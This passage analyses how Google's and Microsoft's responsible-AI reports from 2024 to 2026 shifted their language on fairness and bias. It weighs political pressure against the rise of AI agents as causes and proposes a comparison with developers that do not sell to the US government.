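If political pressure also reached the companies, their annual reports are an obvious place to look. Google's wording did change between 2024 and 2026.

| Report | Words about fairness and bias | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2024 | "Fairness & Bias" on a timeline of research; tests for "safety and fairness" | Responsibility at every stage of development |
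| Google, February 2025 | "minimizing unfair bias"; two tests for stereotyping | Safety, privacy and security |
| Google, February 2026 | Neither "fairness" nor "bias"; "equity" once | AI agents and the most advanced models |
| Microsoft, May 2024 | Foreword names fairness and inclusiveness among six values | Releasing generative AI |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Foreword names neither | Agents, misuse, performance across languages |

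In 2024 Google described testing products after launch for "safety and fairness". In 2025 it repeatedly used the phrase "safety, privacy, and security", though it still reported testing its Gemma models for stereotypes and listed a research paper on bias in health advice. By 2026, Google's report used the word "equity" only in a passage about eye screening for Aboriginal communities in Australia.

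The timing makes the shift hard to explain by politics alone. Google's emphasis had begun to change by February 2025, when it published the second report. That was before NIST sent out its new agreement and five months before the order on "woke AI", although Trump had already taken office and issued his January order. The 2026 report came after the July order, but Google says it chose the subjects because its models had become more capable and had started to act on users' behalf. Both reasons may have played a part.

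Google's 2026 report also kept plenty of material on present harms, covering child safety, mental health and the effect of AI on teenagers. Like the British government, Google now says less about bias but hasn't turned from present harms to future ones.

Microsoft's change is smaller. In the foreword to its 2024 report, Microsoft listed fairness and inclusiveness among the values behind its products, and elsewhere in the report it said that its red team had begun to look for stereotyping. A year later, it said that trustworthy AI is "good for business". In the 2026 foreword, Microsoft says that its principles have lasted well but doesn't list them, though it still names fairness and inclusiveness among them on the report's web page.

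Some fairness work may now go by another name. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that it is trying to make AI more reliable in languages with little training data, and it helped launch a public ranking of speech-recognition systems that began with 39 African languages. Making a system understand Swahili speakers as well as English speakers is fairness work, but Microsoft presents it as improving performance and access. Counting uses of the word "fairness" in the report would miss this work, and counting staff by job title might miss the people doing it.

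A better test of political influence would compare these reports with those of developers that don't sell to the US government. If those developers also stopped writing about bias in 2025 and 2026, the rise of AI agents would be the more likely reason. If only federal suppliers stopped, political pressure would look more plausible, and researchers could then check whether those suppliers had also cut fairness staff.
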